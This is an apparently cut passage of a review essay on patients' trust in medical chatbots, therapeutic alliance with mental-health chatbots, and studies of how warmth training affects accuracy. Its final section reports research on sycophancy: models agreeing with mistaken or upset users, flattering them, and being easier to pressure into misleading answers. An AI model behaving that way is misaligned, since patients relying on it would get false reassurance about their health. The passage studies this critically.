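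The improvement in attitudes is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group. Half an hour with a nurse or a good questionnaire might have improved attitudes just as much. Patients also knew that someone was watching, and they received $25 for taking part, later raised to $50. More importantly, the supervising physician talked to each patient straight after the chat, answering concerns and correcting any errors, before the patient filled in the second survey, so the survey measured the combined effect of the chatbot and that conversation.

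Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. Such ties are common in early trials of a product, and Brodeur and colleagues report the poor trust ratings openly. Still, an independent team should repeat the study with a control group before anyone relies on the change in attitudes.

Even a real improvement in patients' attitudes to AI would not show that their new trust was warranted. They formed their opinions before the researchers had settled the final diagnoses, which they did from medical records eight weeks later. A direct test would compare patients whose diagnosis AMIE had listed with the ten whose diagnosis it had missed. If both groups warmed to AI equally, something other than accuracy had raised their trust. The questions were also about AI in general. A patient who leaves with a better opinion of AI might take her next symptom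 to a general chatbot with no physician watching, without having learnt anything about that chatbot's reliability.

### When AI contradicts the doctor

A patient's trust in a chatbot can also affect her trust in her doctor. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 US adults, who had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex". An LLM played the doctor, because human doctors could not have given everyone a consistent session. Dr. Alex used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, recommended this therapy, and offered to get a second opinion from CareBot, an AI assistant that either agreed or disagreed.

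When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants thought the medical question was more uncertain, which lowered their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but also thought the doctor lazier, perhaps for needing the help. Penn State's own account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), reports instead that disagreement made the doctor seem lazier, but the paper's abstract is the better authority on this point. Tutella adds that disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

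These effects appeared when participants found Dr. Alex human-like, as more than half did. It is uncertain how far the effects would apply to a human doctor the patient has known for years. The sample was small, and a disagreement about therapy for everyday stress is much less alarming than one about a tumour.

Less trust in the doctor is sometimes appropriate, because a patient should be less certain than before if a capable second system disagrees for good reasons. In Tutella's article, Chen suggests that doctors communicate such disagreement implicitly, by saying that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. That would protect the patient's trust, but it could hide something she would want to know. Chen's colleague S. Shyam Sundar suggests explaining why the AI might be wrong, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients. If true, this explanation gives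 the patient a reason to weigh the two opinions differently.

People can trust a doctor less merely because the doctor uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose description either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and 3.16 for diagnosis. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic. It is hard to see why using software for paperwork would make a doctor less competent, so at least some of this distrust seems unwarranted.

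### The harm of trusting too little

A patient who ignores a chatbot's correct advice to go to hospital is in as much danger as one who follows its wrong advice to stay at home, and may have nobody else to ask that night. Yet most warnings about medical chatbots concern people who trust them too much.

The experiments by Reis and Landrum support part of this case, because people in them discounted sound advice. In five studies described in the American Marketing Association's article, people told that their symptoms needed no medical care were less willing to follow that advice from AI than from a human, mainly because they found the AI's diagnosis less trustworthy. The reluctance was stronger in people with more health anxiety. They have the most to gain from correct reassurance, and without it they may lose sleep or pay for an appointment they don't need.

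If people doubt AI mainly when it reassures them, though, their distrust is usually less dangerous than doubting its warnings would be. They may book an unnecessary appointment, which wastes time and money and takes a slot from someone else, but ignoring a correct warning could mean a missed heart attack. The article's title suggests that people doubt AI's warnings less often.

Distrust of doctors may also affect how much people trust a chatbot. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18, and they did not rate ChatGPT any higher. Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews with patients who trusted a health system's chatbot more because it was convenient and did not judge them. This was particularly true of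 patients from groups with historical reasons to distrust health care.

A chatbot might therefore reach people who would otherwise get no advice. Earlier research cited by Landrum and colleagues links medical scepticism to putting off doctor's visits and having no regular doctor. Trusting the chatbot helps such a person if it leads her to have a lump examined, but if she uses it to put off the visit for another year, she might have been better off trusting neither the chatbot nor doctors.

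None of these studies followed patients to see whether rejecting a chatbot's correct advice harmed their health. The evidence for undertrust is mostly ratings and stated intentions, usually about somebody else's symptoms. The evidence that people follow wrong advice has much the same weakness, so neither shows which error does more harm in practice. The answer will also change as chatbots do, because Maria's habits suit a chatbot that is right 80% of the time better than one that is right 95%.

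## Whether patients form a therapeutic alliance with software, and whether it helps them

Therapeutic alliance concerns a patient's sense of working together with whoever is helping them. A patient can rely completely on a pharmacist's advice about doses without having that sense. Nearly all the research on whether people form an alliance with a chatbot comes from mental health apps. The exceptions include a relaxation app for people with cancer and a programme for parents.

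### Goals, tasks and bond

Freud noticed that his best results could disappear if something disturbed a patient's personal relationship with him, and later psychoanalysts called the cooperative part of that relationship the alliance. In a 1979 paper, the American psychologist Edward Bordin turned the idea into a theory that applies to any kind of therapy. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, credit Bordin with the now familiar definition of the alliance by its goals, tasks and bond.

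A man who has panic attacks on trains might have the goal of travelling to work by train again. The tasks are to ride one stop, then two, and to write down each time what he feared and what happened. The bond is the trust and regard between him and his therapist that get him onto the platform on a day when he would rather stay at home. If he likes his therapist and wants to ride trains again, but thinks these tasks are a ridiculous way to achieve that, the treatment will probably stall despite the bond and the shared goal.

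Bordin expected different therapies to make different demands on the relationship. A patient may need a stronger bond to face a fear than to learn a breathing exercise. A chatbot that teaches breathing exercises might therefore work with a weaker bond than a therapist needs.

The most widely used measure is the Working Alliance Inventory, which Horvath and Greenberg published in 1989. Its revised short form has 12 statements, four each about goals, tasks and bond. Patients rate each one from 1 (seldom true) to 5 (always true), and researchers average the ratings. One goal statement is "We agree on what is important for me to work on." To study a chatbot, researchers usually replace the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name, as in "I believe Woebot likes me."

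Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 alliance measures in the research they reviewed. Even the well-established ones share less than half their variance, so two of them can rank the same patients quite differently.

### How closely alliance goes with recovery

A meta-analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients found a correlation of 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299) between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. Earlier meta-analyses had estimated the correlation at between 0.21 and 0.29. In 23 studies of therapy delivered over the internet, the correlation was 0.275. The search for studies ended in 2017, so the meta-analysis included no studies of generative chatbots.

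Squaring the correlation shows that about 8% of the variation in outcomes goes with variation in alliance. If alliance and outcome both follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. The link is modest, but few things about therapy predict its results as consistently.

It is less clear that the alliance causes recovery, since patients who improve early may then rate the alliance more highly. Some patients also get on well with most people and tend to recover with most treatments. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) describes a continuing debate about whether the alliance is merely a by-product of such factors. Researchers cannot easily settle the debate with a trial,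 because they cannot assign patients to have a good relationship with their therapist.

### Rupture and repair

A good alliance includes disagreements. An alliance rupture is a temporary breakdown in which patient and therapist disagree about goals, stop cooperating on tasks, or feel tension in their bond. According to *From Alliance to Nexus* (Cadena, Walther and Brünahl, 2026), ruptures often occur when a therapist challenges a patient, and a growing body of research suggests that repairing them can produce new insights and strengthen the alliance.

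Flückiger and colleagues give an example from the fifth session of treatment for anxiety. The client, who is supposed to be keeping a diary of his thoughts, calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks whether he means the diary or the thoughts in it, without insisting on the diary or dropping it. The client means a bit of both. He says he used to be wilder, before he had a wife, children and a good job, and he fears what an honest look at that side of himself might lead to. The therapist then asks whether his wife is reading the diary. The client has thought about discussing it with her but isn't sure he should.

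A chatbot that agreed the diary was silly and suggested something more enjoyable would have kept the conversation pleasant, and the client might have rated it highly. But it would have missed why he was avoiding the task.

Repairing the alliance also depends on the patient staying. A client who is annoyed with a therapist usually has another appointment where either of them can bring it up, but a chatbot user can close the app and never open it again.

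### The scores chatbots receive

Most published alliance scores come from people who kept using the app, because those who have stopped do not fill in questionnaires about it. The largest study, *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021), covers Woebot, a scripted chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in short daily conversations. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 completed the questionnaires within five days of starting.

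Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, studied Wysa, a chatbot that interprets what users type but answers with replies written by people. They invited 67,215 new users and analysed the 1,205 who agreed, finished the questions and showed signs of anxiety or depression. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, studied Lumy, the scripted chatbot in a relaxation app for adults with cancer.

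| Chatbot | When users answered | Bond | Goals | Tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Within 5 days | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.36 |
| Wysa | Within 5 days | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.64 |
| Lumy | Week 4 | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 | 3.43 |

Wysa's overall score was 3.75 three days later, but only 226 people answered the second time and the change was not statistically significant.

Generative chatbots have also scored well. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pat, which helps parents in Argentina and Paraguay to manage their children's behaviour. Pat's average alliance score was 4.10 at weeks 4 and 8 and 4.04 at week 12. But the parents also attended live groups led by therapists, who reviewed their use of Pat and set its weekly modules, so goodwill towards the therapists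 may have raised the chatbot's scores. The steady average also does not show that the alliance lasted, because 59 of the 88 parents answered only once.

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, is the best-known generative chatbot in this research. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave 106 of them access to Therabot. Users sent it an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. Their symptoms improved more than the control group's, and their alliance scores were similar to those of patients in ordinary outpatient therapy.

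Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. This comparison used scores from other patients in other studies, as nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist.

Ranking these chatbots, with Pat first and Woebot last, would mean very little because the studies differ in their participants and questionnaires. A parent who has used Pat for a month alongside a therapist-led group is in a very different position from someone who downloaded Woebot a few days earlier. In the cancer study, the statements about goals and tasks referred to the app and those about the bond referred to Lumy, so the overall score combines opinions of both. Woebot's developer conducted the Woebot study, and the studies of Wysa and Pat have co-authors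 from the companies behind those chatbots.

Comparisons with human therapists have similar problems. Darcy and colleagues compared Woebot's bond score of 3.84, measured after a few days, with scores of 4.0 for individual therapy and 3.8 for group therapy, which other researchers had collected after two to eight weeks. They did not test the differences statistically. The "human-level" claim in their title is also based on the bond score, which was Woebot's best result.

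All three chatbots in the table scored highest on bond and lowest on tasks. Woebot's users agreed most with "Woebot and I respect each other" (4.20) and least with a statement that they were clearer about how they might change (2.53). The low score is unsurprising in the first week, since it takes time to see how to change. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a chatbot can seem friendly well before it has been much use.

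### What users mean by a bond

People who say a scripted program respects them might believe it literally, or they might mean that its messages are polite. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, explored this with 26 university students in New Zealand. The students used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. They took screenshots of moments that mattered emotionally and discussed them in weekly interviews.

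Eighteen students described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the chatbots, and eight described none. Those with a bond compared the chatbot to a friend, a coach or a therapist. One student with a light bond realised after stopping that they "actually kind of missed" Woebot. Those without a bond called the chatbots a tool or a stranger. Students with low well-being reported a bond somewhat less often (7 of 12, compared with 11 of 14), but the groups are too small to conclude much from the difference.

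Much of what the students called a bond was closer to agreement on tasks. One felt supported because the chatbot described an exercise as something "we" would do together. Others felt closer to the chatbot when it brought up something they had said on an earlier day, or when its advice was useful. Students disagreed about whether they or the chatbot should lead the conversation. Woebot chose the topics and mostly offered set replies, which one student found restful and another found "boring and mundane". Wysa let users type freely and left them to start the conversation, which suited people with something to say but frustrated a student who had nothing to share. One student wanted to lead on bad days and follow on ordinary ones.

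The bonds also broke easily. A student who told Wysa about a bad mood and hoped for comfort got "a bunch of hotlines" instead. Another said the illusion broke when they remembered that Wysa was an app whose developer needed good ratings. A third said Woebot's identical daily reply was boring and made them feel a bit lonely. The students did not describe either chatbot detecting and repairing these small ruptures.

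The study may overstate how often bonds form. The students had volunteered because chatbots interested them, and an interviewer repeatedly asked them about their relationship with the app. By the fourth week, these questions might have led even someone who would never have thought of an app that way to describe a relationship. Both chatbots relied mainly on scripts at the time, and a generative chatbot should be better at following what a user types.

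Fewer people may talk this way when no interviewer is asking. Beatty and colleagues searched 950 users' conversations with Wysa for signs of a bond. They found that users expressed gratitude in 212 and treated Wysa as a person in 87. Fifteen users complained that it misunderstood them or repeated itself. One grateful user told Wysa that it was the only "person" who helped and listened. That would count towards a strong bond on a questionnaire, but it could also be a sign of emotional dependence.

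### Whether a stronger alliance goes with improvement

Schläpfer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether alliance with a chatbot predicts how patients do later, because they measured alliance well before the outcome. The 117 people with cancer rated the alliance in week 4 and their distress in week 10. Those who reported a stronger alliance were slightly less distressed later, with earlier distress, age, sex and expectations held constant. The correlation was −0.18 (−0.35 to 0.00), so alliance accounted for about 3% of the remaining variation in distress.

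Agreement on tasks (−0.20) and on goals (−0.19) predicted lower distress, but the bond's association with distress (−0.10) was not significant. The developers had worked hard on the bond, having Lumy send warm messages, use the user's nickname and praise progress, and users rated it higher than the other components. Many gave it nearly the maximum score, and with so little variation the study may have missed a real effect. Schläpfer and colleagues also suggest that a bond may grow because people feel better. They cite several other studies of digital treatment in which tasks mattered more than the bond.

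The analysis excluded 160 people who provided too little data, though they were similar to the others at the start. People who initially expected more from the app also reported a stronger alliance. Controlling for expectations deals with part of this problem, but one short questionnaire is unlikely to capture all the ways hopeful patients differ from doubtful ones.

A larger trial found a much stronger link. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Students with a stronger perceived alliance used the platform more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31) and improved more (−0.58, where a negative figure means fewer symptoms). The trial did not randomise the strength of the alliance,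 so the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

The platform also reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, by 2.17 points on a 21-point scale. The difference between the platform and the waiting list was almost the same, at 2.15 points, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting.

A therapeutic alliance might help patients by encouraging them to keep using the chatbot. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. But the frequent use could equally well have strengthened the alliance, and it is only useful if the conversations help.

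People can also improve for reasons unrelated to alliance. *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety* suggests that structure, repetition and easy access may explain most of the benefit of such programs. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small three-week trial. In it, 44 adults used a therapy chatbot that asked about their problem and what they hoped for and then guided them to a small next step, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to the group that used neither.

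The therapy chatbot did not do better than ChatGPT, but this is only weak evidence that explicit work on goals and tasks does not matter a great deal. Only 39% of the therapy chatbot's users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference. Kuta and colleagues also did not measure alliance, so the ChatGPT users may have formed one too.

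### The Swedish trial

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) separated what patients received from what they believed they were receiving. The trial randomly assigned 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety to one of six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, with exercises such as facing feared social situations, while the sixth waited.

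In four of the groups, participants received written feedback on their homework about once a week. Half got feedback from a human and half from an OpenAI model (GPT-5.1 for all but the first weeks). Within each half, the researchers told some people the truth about the source and told the others the opposite. Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. The fifth group took the course without feedback.

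Before the trial, 349 participants rated how credible the treatment would be with feedback from a human and with feedback from AI. The human version averaged 35.0 and the AI version 30.0, and 74% of participants found the human version more credible.

On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, people who took the course in any form ended 13.6 points lower than the waiting group, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. The real source of the feedback, its stated source, and whether the two matched had no detectable effect on symptoms or alliance. Alliance ratings rose during treatment in all four feedback groups.

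#### Whether AI feedback was as good

A trial can fail to find a difference because it is too small, so Hlynsson and colleagues also ran a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new treatment could plausibly be worse than the old one by more than a set margin. They set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The AI groups ended 1.15 points more anxious than the human groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The interval extends past the 3.32-point margin and includes zero, so the trial showed neither that AI feedback was as good as human feedback nor that it was worse.

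All the estimates slightly favour the human feedback. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, the gap was 3.12 points after adjustment for their starting scores, though these people may not be typical. A second statistical method gave probabilities of about 79% that the difference was within the margin, 17% that AI was worse by more than the margin, and 4% that it was better by more than that.

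The trial ended early, with 263 of the planned 480 participants. That left only a 50% to 60% chance of passing the non-inferiority test even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. Only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups provided final scores. The researchers say they set the non-inferiority margin in advance, but they did not register the trial publicly until April 2026, eight months after recruitment began.

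A licensed psychologist also read every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them, which is an encouraging sign of their quality. However, the model was commenting on homework from a structured course, which is much easier than responding to whatever a distressed person writes. The human therapists did not set an especially high standard for comparison either, since 10 of the 13 were psychology students in their final term.

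#### Whether participants believed what they were told

At the end, participants rated the source of their feedback from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

| | Told it was human | Told it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 58.3 | 30.4 |
| AI feedback | 34.8 | 22.3 |

The labels shifted participants' beliefs about who was writing to them, but hardly any seem to have been convinced that it was a human. Those who received AI feedback labelled as human leaned towards thinking it was AI. The trial therefore compared people who suspected AI with people who suspected it more strongly, and it provides little evidence about what happens when patients firmly believe that a person is reading their words. Participants also knew how the treatment had gone when they guessed, which may have influenced their answers.

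#### Whether feedback or alliance mattered

People in the self-help group, who received no feedback, did just as well as those who received AI or human feedback, ending with an average of 24.4 points compared with 26.2. AI and human feedback would also have had similar results if neither helped, so their similarity is weak evidence that either did. The comparison with the self-help group is uncertain, because only 20 of its 44 members gave final scores, and those who stayed may have been the most motivated. But the simplest explanation is that the exercises produced most of the improvement.

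In an exploratory analysis of 86 people, a stronger alliance in one phase of the treatment predicted slightly lower anxiety in the next (b = −0.11, p = .037). A participant who rated the alliance 10 points higher than another with the same anxiety would, on average, score about 1.1 points lower on the 68-point anxiety scale a few weeks later. Anxiety did not predict later alliance. One would expect this pattern if alliance helps people recover, and it fits research on human therapy, cited in the paper, in which a better alliance in one session predicted fewer symptoms by the next.

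The effect is tiny, though, and Hlynsson and colleagues say it would not remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests they ran. The analysis also compares different people, so an optimistic temperament could produce both the high ratings and the later improvement. They tried a model that separates such lasting differences from changes within each person, but had too little data to fit it.

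Their paper concludes that the barrier to AI support may be patients' expectations rather than how well it works. The results suggest that initial scepticism need not make treatment less effective, at least among people who joined a trial whose recruitment mentioned AI. But it is too early to say that expectations are the main barrier, because the trial could not rule out a meaningful disadvantage for AI.

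### Whether alliance needs a partner who cares

Some people think all these scores measure the wrong thing. They argue that an alliance needs two parties, and that a chatbot cannot be one of them because it cannot commit itself to anything or care what happens. When a therapist agrees to help the man with panic attacks, she takes on an obligation. She will be there on Thursday, ask about the train, and feel some responsibility if he gets worse. A chatbot can produce the same words of agreement without taking on an obligation or feeling responsible.

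Many members of the public share the doubt. *A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) analysed 7,949 YouTube comments about AI and mental health. Commenters valued AI where human care was missing, but thought it too validating and unable to reproduce a real encounter with a therapist. The paper also raises the possibility that an apparent alliance is the user's projection onto the system.

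Cadena and colleagues make a more practical objection. They argue that people can only agree on a goal if one of them could have disagreed, and that current chatbots tend to flatter users and avoid challenging them. A chatbot that seems to agree with a user's goal is then only repeating it. Suppose a dangerously underweight woman tells a chatbot that she wants to lose five kilos, and it draws up a plan. She could truthfully give it the highest score for agreement on goals and tasks, and a good therapist who refused would get a much lower score that day.

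The usual reply is that therapy works through the patient's experience of the therapist. Patients cannot see what their therapists feel, and a therapist who hides boredom well may get excellent ratings and results. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy (2016)*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that alliance is related to how empathic and genuine the therapist seems. If seeming empathic and genuine is enough, a chatbot might succeed too. Woebot's users reported a bond with it even though its scripts openly identify it as a robot.

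That reply is partly convincing. The Swedish participants' alliance ratings were not detectably lower when they were told that AI was writing to them, but in experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people felt less supported by the same words if they thought AI had written them. Patients also judge whether a therapist is genuine, not only whether she is pleasant, so some of them probably care whether the words are sincere. The reply also does not address the case of the underweight woman, whose experience of the conversation was excellent.

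Cadena and colleagues would use alliance questionnaires only for chatbots that challenge users, notice ruptures and repair them, and they believe that no current system qualifies. Their evidence for this is mainly studies in which chatbots explored less and asked fewer questions than therapists. They did not test current systems against their own checklist. They also require that a qualifying chatbot work without human supervision, which is odd because it would exclude a chatbot that challenged patients well while a psychologist supervised it. Researchers could test the central requirement now by giving a chatbot a goal that a good therapist would question, checking whether it objects, and then observing how it responds when the user gets annoyed.

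A chatbot could pass that test without caring about anyone. An observer can check in a transcript whether it found out what the patient wants, proposed steps that serve that goal and objected to a harmful plan. The bond is different, because a patient may rely on it for things the software cannot do. The woman waiting to book her biopsy can agree with a chatbot that she will sleep tonight and ring the clinic tomorrow, and this may help her whether or not it has any feelings about her. If she comes to think of it as a friend who is looking out for her, she may also expect it to notice if she never rings.

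## When warmth reduces accuracy or encourages dependence

People soften hard truths and sometimes tell white lies to protect their friendships. Chatbots learn from text written by people, and developers usually train them further on what people like. They can therefore develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth.

Suppose the woman with the mammogram writes, "I feel awful tonight. 4C is one of the low ones, isn't it?" 4C is the highest-risk of the three subcategories. A chatbot can gently tell her this, or it can falsely agree with her, which would probably help her sleep better.

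### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers commonly finish training an LLM by asking people which of two replies they prefer. They use the answers to build a second model that predicts people's preferences, then adjust the LLM until its replies score well with that model. If raters choose an agreeable reply slightly more often than a correct one, the LLM learns to agree slightly more, even if nobody asked for flattery. Raters without medical training may not notice that the agreeable reply is wrong.

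Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, showed how strong this incentive can be, though they studied personal conflicts rather than medical questions. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic one were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have released the sycophantic version.

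Leading models already tend to agree with users too much. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) note in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* that OpenAI has rolled back changes that made its chatbot too agreeable.

Raters may also reward agreement when they mean to reward empathy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that replies people rated as more sycophantic also tended to get higher ratings for empathy, but not for trust. Cheng's participants did trust the sycophantic chatbot more, perhaps because they had not recognised its agreement as flattery.

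In medicine, sycophancy can mean giving in to a patient who presses for the wrong treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) lists typical requests in emergency departments, including antibiotics for a viral infection, a CT scan for an uncomplicated headache and opioids for acute low back pain.

### Five models retrained to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether a warmer style alone makes a model less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations with more empathy, validation and informality, while keeping the meaning the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, a small and a large Llama model, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

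The test had 500 questions each on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The researchers took the medical questions from MedQA, a collection of exam questions, and reworded them to sound like someone asking about a relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old..."). The models gave free-text answers. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades.

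The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The rise was 8.6 points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 28.6%, the increase is 8.6 percentage points, but the model makes 43% more errors. Accounts of this study often confuse the two measures. The press release by Rocher and colleagues refers to 10% to 30% more mistakes, while the paper's abstract gives the same range in percentage points. Neither version matches the averages for the four tests, so the range presumably describes particular models and conditions.

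The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows the gap between the warm models and the originals in each case.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
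| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. But the warm models lost the most accuracy when users were upset, mistaken or both, like a frightened patient who has misread her report. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models call the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

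Standard tests would not have detected the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest Llama, did about as well on broad knowledge and mathematics. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points.

In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. This suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the warm models' additional errors, although the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

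They also tried simply instructing models to be warm. The losses were usually smaller and less consistent, but when users expressed false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama.

### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the retraining. They rebuilt the training set with about ten times as many conversations and added a control that the Oxford team had not used, training on ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone. On medical exam questions, this did nearly as much damage as warm replies:

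| Model | Correct before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

The proposed explanation is that the models were trained on long, rambling chats and then tested on single factual questions, so they lost some of their earlier skill.

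That is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold-trained models, which were trained on the same chats as the warm ones and lost little or no accuracy. Model size may explain part of the conflict, since Shi's models were all small and the Oxford team cold-trained only larger ones. Shi's medical exam was also multiple choice, which leaves less room for a reassuring tone to distort the answer.

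The new study also does not settle whether warmth increases sycophancy. Every retrained version gave the agreeable answer more than 90% of the time on the study's sycophancy test, so warmth had little room to raise the rate.

Shi and colleagues then built two versions of a smaller training set from material that resembled the tests. One used a warm tone throughout. The other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for mistaken users, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. Neither version caused the large losses seen before, and the uniformly warm models did slightly better than the others on the medical exam.

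However, the uniformly warm models did worse under pressure to mislead. In a test of whether a model's answers stay consistent with its beliefs, they scored 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for the versions with matched tone. Both had trained on the same questions, so the style of the answers probably made the difference. In a preliminary run with one model, rewarding empathy directly also weakened honesty and factual recall. The paper's title is therefore too favorable to empathy. Its results show that much of the general loss in accuracy is not due to warmth, but they do not rule out that warmth makes models easier to pressure into misleading people.

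Other work from 2026 suggests that developers can at least loosen the link:

- *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters who were more or less agreeable. The more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the models, but not in the other four.
- *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained four models on replies by less agreeable characters. All became warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. Before this training, the internal patterns for warmth and for compliance overlapped heavily in a Llama model but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen.
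- *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes training data with replies at five levels of warmth, designed so that the warmer ones are no more sycophantic.

These results suggest that the trade-off is a common side effect of current training methods rather than inevitable. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect, and they suggest training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Most of the models in these studies are much smaller or older than the ones patients use now, so it is unclear how far the newest chatbots share the problem.

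### When patients prefer the wrong treatment

Patients' expectations sometimes conflict with medical guidelines even when no flattery is involved. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in Bangalore, India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections and give unnecessary injections.

The researchers worked with local physicians to write chats about a man with a cold, a toddler with viral diarrhoea and a young woman with tension headaches. In each case, two chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis and differed only in the treatment they recommended. One followed the guidelines, recommending, for example, rest, fluids and paracetamol for the cold. The other recommended treatments that patients there often receive, with antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler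 and an injection for the headaches. A hundred adults at a large institution, from security guards to researchers, read both versions of each chat and chose which advice they would accept.

Fifty-four percent of participants mostly chose the customary treatment. This is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, although the paper describes it as a majority rejecting guideline-based advice. Among people who had not gone beyond school, 72% preferred the customary treatment, compared with 36% of graduates.

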